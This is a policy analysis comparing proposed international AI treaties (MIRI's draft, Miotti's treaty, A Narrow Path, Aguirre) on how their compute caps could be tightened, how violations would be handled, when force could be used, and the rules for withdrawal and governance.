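Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body ordinarily proposes changes to the limits, and either Council member can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that states must register, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General may then reissue it.

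Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. Consensus does guard against proposals to raise a cap, but a fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve, so a government that wants looser rules only has to veto reductions. The agreement could instead schedule a cut every year and require both governments to agree before skipping one.

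The table shows what restoring each draft's original strictness would require after a tenfold improvement. For *A Narrow Path*, it assumes each country's AI Safety Board would set the limits, as in ControlAI's brief on national regulators.

| Draft | New cap | New cluster line | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | 10²³ FLOP | 1.6 H100-equivalents | Director-General for 30 days, then the Council |
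| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²³ FLOP | No number to change | Yearly conference, later an agency |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10 H100s for a licence | National boards |
| Aguirre | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 101 H100s for remote permission | International agency, once it exists |

Changing MIRI's cap might be least urgent. Developers may use only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP, so they couldn't legally use the new method there. Below that threshold, they may use any method without reporting it, and the new method could let a run of just under 10²² FLOP match one that used to take nearly 10²³. The Director-General could start by lowering the reporting threshold to 10²¹ FLOP and leave the cap unchanged for developers who keep to the older methods.

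The cluster threshold would be much harder to lower. With the new method, 16 unregistered H100s could match a run at the old cap in 73 days instead of two years. To bring that back to two years, states would have to register anyone with two H100s, which cost about $62,000 in 2025. The draft gives states 120 days to find and move clusters when the agreement begins, but it sets no timetable for doing so if the threshold is lowered later. An emergency change would expire before most of the newly covered owners had registered.

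Under Miotti's draft treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but the treaty has no voting rule for these meetings. A future agency would take over adjusting the thresholds. Because the treaty bans possessing and using models above the cap, lowering it would also outlaw existing models above the new limit. A company that had legally trained a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have to give it up if the cap fell below that level, even though a new training method does not make an old model more dangerous. The treaty needs a separate rule for models that were legal when their developers trained them.

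A national board could lower a limit without a foreign veto, but developers could then move their training runs to countries that kept the old one. The board would also struggle to lower the speed limit that *A Narrow Path* proposes for data centres. A tenfold cut would prohibit sites with more than about 1,010 H100s, which would close or break up most large AI data centres. If the board instead made a tenfold cut to the training cap alone, a site running at the existing speed limit could reach the new cap in 116 days, compared with 3.2 years for the old one.

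Aguirre's remote governor could apply a new cap by allowing each run less computation, without another search for chips. This would be the quickest method once suitable hardware was in place. The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would also be easier to tighten, because a lower threshold would lead to more audits but no automatic bans.

### From a complaint to a penalty

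Suppose a company hides 2,000 H100s in a warehouse and begins a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip performance, the run would take 29 days. If the company's own government finds the run, that government must halt it.

If a foreign government discovers the run on the tenth day, it can use the dispute procedure in Article XI by notifying the Director-General, the Council and the company's government. The company's government then has five days to explain itself. The article doesn't require it to switch off the chips during those five days unless it accepts that there is an illegal run. By the end of that period, the run could have used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of it since the complaint.

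Scher and colleagues chose five days because software moves quickly, and they say even that may be too long. A shorter deadline would leave less time to investigate. It would be better to switch off the suspected chips during the investigation and compensate the owner if the complaint proved wrong.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can go to the Council, which may ask for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Taking the chips would prevent another run, but the company could keep the illegally trained model on a portable drive. Article XI doesn't mention deleting models. The Council should be able to order deletion, though nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

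These penalties require consensus, so the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that government's agreement. Taking away the accused government's vote would work for inspections but would be unfair for penalties, because the accuser would decide the case alone. A panel of experts from other countries could decide whether a violation had occurred and leave the two governments to negotiate the penalty.

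Miotti's 2023 treaty has fewer penalties. Apart from requiring reports to the UN Security Council, it leaves states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. But it also requires governments to practise an emergency response by regularly testing whether they can stop a run before or just after it crosses the cap, or cut off access to a dangerous model. MIRI could usefully borrow this requirement, because a deadline measured in hours won't help if officials don't know who can turn off the power.

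### When a government may use force

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows "protective actions" against both members and non-members, including cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A government needs credible evidence of activity that breaks the agreement and aims at superintelligence, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, it must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

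As soon as security permits, the attacking government must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action, but a government doesn't need its permission beforehand. Either Council member could veto a finding against its own attack.

The draft allows force in more cases than "last resort" suggests. Because it presumes that unauthorised runs above the limits aim at superintelligence, evidence of a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be enough to meet the requirement that the run has that aim. Proportionality should rule out bombing a company that its own government is willing to shut down. In a dispute between governments, though, one side could use urgency as an excuse to skip the earlier steps, because sanctions usually take months to work and a large cluster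 can reach the cap in little more than a day.

An annex could reserve force for much larger projects, or for states that had refused both inspection and shutdown. Violators could then cheat on a smaller scale without facing force, but governments could still respond with sanctions and seizures.

The legal basis is also doubtful. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if an armed attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about when a state may strike before an attack, and a training run is a much less obvious threat than an army gathering at a border. Members could promise not to treat each other's protective actions as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind a country that never joined.

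### Escalation between nuclear powers

A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These examples show that governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so they are poor evidence that a nuclear power would tolerate such an attack.

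Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty's terms, and that clear rules make deterrence more effective and help to prevent abuse. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* supports part of this argument. It recommends that governments announce early which AI activities would provoke a response, because late announcements are more dangerous. It also argues that refusing to cooperate itself creates nuclear instability.

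Advance warning makes it less likely that a government will cross a line by accident, but it doesn't help when the evidence of a breach is mistaken. From outside, an undeclared data centre running a weather forecast can look much like one training a forbidden model. A government that expected an attack might also move its chips to a military base, which would look even more suspicious. Article XII should require the suspecting government to offer an immediate joint inspection before any strike on a nuclear power. If the offer is genuine, an innocent government can prevent the attack by accepting it.

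Scher and colleagues also mention mutual killswitches, which would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's registered clusters. Another option they mention is keeping important AI equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it after a breach. Aguirre describes chips that stop working if moved to the wrong location. These measures would be far less dangerous than missiles, but they wouldn't work against a secret cluster of older chips.

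### Shutting down a company

*A Narrow Path* would let a national regulator revoke licences, prosecute individuals, stop a training run or a whole project, and remove the responsible team. In extreme cases, the regulator could dissolve the company and auction its assets. Cloud providers would also need a way to shut down customers' work. These powers suit the case of the company with 2,000 hidden chips better than sanctions on a whole country, because the regulator could get a court order and send police to the warehouse.

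A shutdown switch held by a cloud provider is useful because the provider can act without the developer's consent. It gives less protection when one company owns both the model and the data centre, so the regulator would need its own means of cutting the power. National penalties also can't do much about a government's own project, so other countries would need the trade and military measures that MIRI discusses, whether or not a treaty mentioned them.

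### Leaving an agreement

Under MIRI's draft, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to Council-approved custodians or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be the target of protective actions.

Miotti uses almost the same test for withdrawal but requires only six months' notice and doesn't make the departing state give up its chips. A government could announce its withdrawal, spend six months preparing a large run, and legally start it the day after leaving. MIRI's requirement that the state give up its chips closes this loophole in principle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties, and that penalties may fail, as they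 did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme.

A state that leaves to build superintelligence is the least likely to surrender its chips. The rule would still reveal that state's intentions early, since other governments could see within weeks whether it had begun to cooperate. A state that leaves over something else, such as unfair inspections, would have to destroy or give away an industry to escape rules it may have had no vote on.

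The draft also doesn't explain how the agreement would work if the United States or China left. The remaining government could become the Council's only member and decide everything alone. Yet Article IV would still require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run above 10²² FLOP, so no such run could go ahead. During the notice period, the departing government would apparently keep its veto, including over who takes its chips. The agreement needs a rule for replacing a departing Council member if it is to last for decades.

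### Whether national regulators could be independent

The independent regulators that *A Narrow Path* proposes would be hard to establish in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and the state. Officials who want a successful national AI company could press a regulator to overlook a training run. Local governments might also protect AI companies that bring them investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local officials under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors.

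A regulator's political independence may matter less than whether outsiders can check its work. China's nuclear regulators aren't politically independent, but they work with IAEA inspectors under agreed technical rules. An AI agreement could similarly require competent staff, standard records and foreign inspections. Inspection teams sent by the central government might also stop local officials from protecting a company, but they couldn't stop that government itself from cheating.

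MIRI's draft relies less on national regulators at declared sites, because inspectors from both countries approve the training runs there. It still depends on national regulators to find small clusters and investigate researchers. An American regulator, like a Chinese one, could face pressure to help a company that its government considered vital to national security.

### States without a vote

Most members would have little control over MIRI's agreement after joining it. They could recommend amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them. An amendment would bind every member once the two governments on the Council agreed to it, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but the conference couldn't change the text.

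Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it can respond quickly and its membership reflects which countries lead in AI. Other countries could still bargain for seats. The Netherlands could bargain hard because the machines needed to make advanced chips come from there. To give countries without such leverage a say, amendments could take effect after a short delay unless a large majority of members objected. Emergency reductions would be exempt from the delay.

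Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, Article I of their draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips and the factories that make them. Taken literally, this would shut down Taiwan's chip industry, on which everyone else depends. Even if a special agreement gave Taiwan the rights of a member, the Council would have to approve transfers of chip-making equipment, so China could block new machines for Taiwanese factories. Taiwan would have little reason to cooperate without a guaranteed right to maintain and replace its equipment.

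*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving every participating country significant means to halt dangerous AI development anywhere. This would protect smaller states from decisions made only in Washington and Beijing, but it would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each of 30 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful order that year would be 26 per cent. Requiring at least three governments to act together would greatly reduce that risk.

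### Misuse of monitoring, and reasons to sign

Governments could use an agreement's records for other purposes. A register of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets, and customer records could help a government find a newspaper or opposition group that rents computing power. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They add that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and inspect nuclear sites. Extending these familiar methods could still do harm, and control by several countries would offer little protection if their governments wanted to watch the same people. The agreement could ban using its records for unrelated investigations and let individuals complain to an independent court.

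Whether governments would sign depends on what they expect to gain. Scher and colleagues think fear of extinction would be enough if leaders took it seriously. They would also offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. China might accept limits while it needs foreign chips, but it would have less to lose by leaving once it could make its own. A reader commenting on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues suggested that companies might support *A Narrow Path* more readily if GUARD could sell shares and access to its models. This could win over investors, but it would also give GUARD, which is responsible for careful research, a reason to hurry.

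MIRI's draft would allow continued use of old models, so whichever country has the strongest private models when the agreement begins could keep that advantage for decades. Both countries would therefore have a reason to train as much as possible before signing. A temporary freeze on the largest runs during negotiations would reduce the rush. Countries with weaker models would probably also want guaranteed access to the stronger ones, at least for uses such as medicine, before they gave up the chance to catch up.
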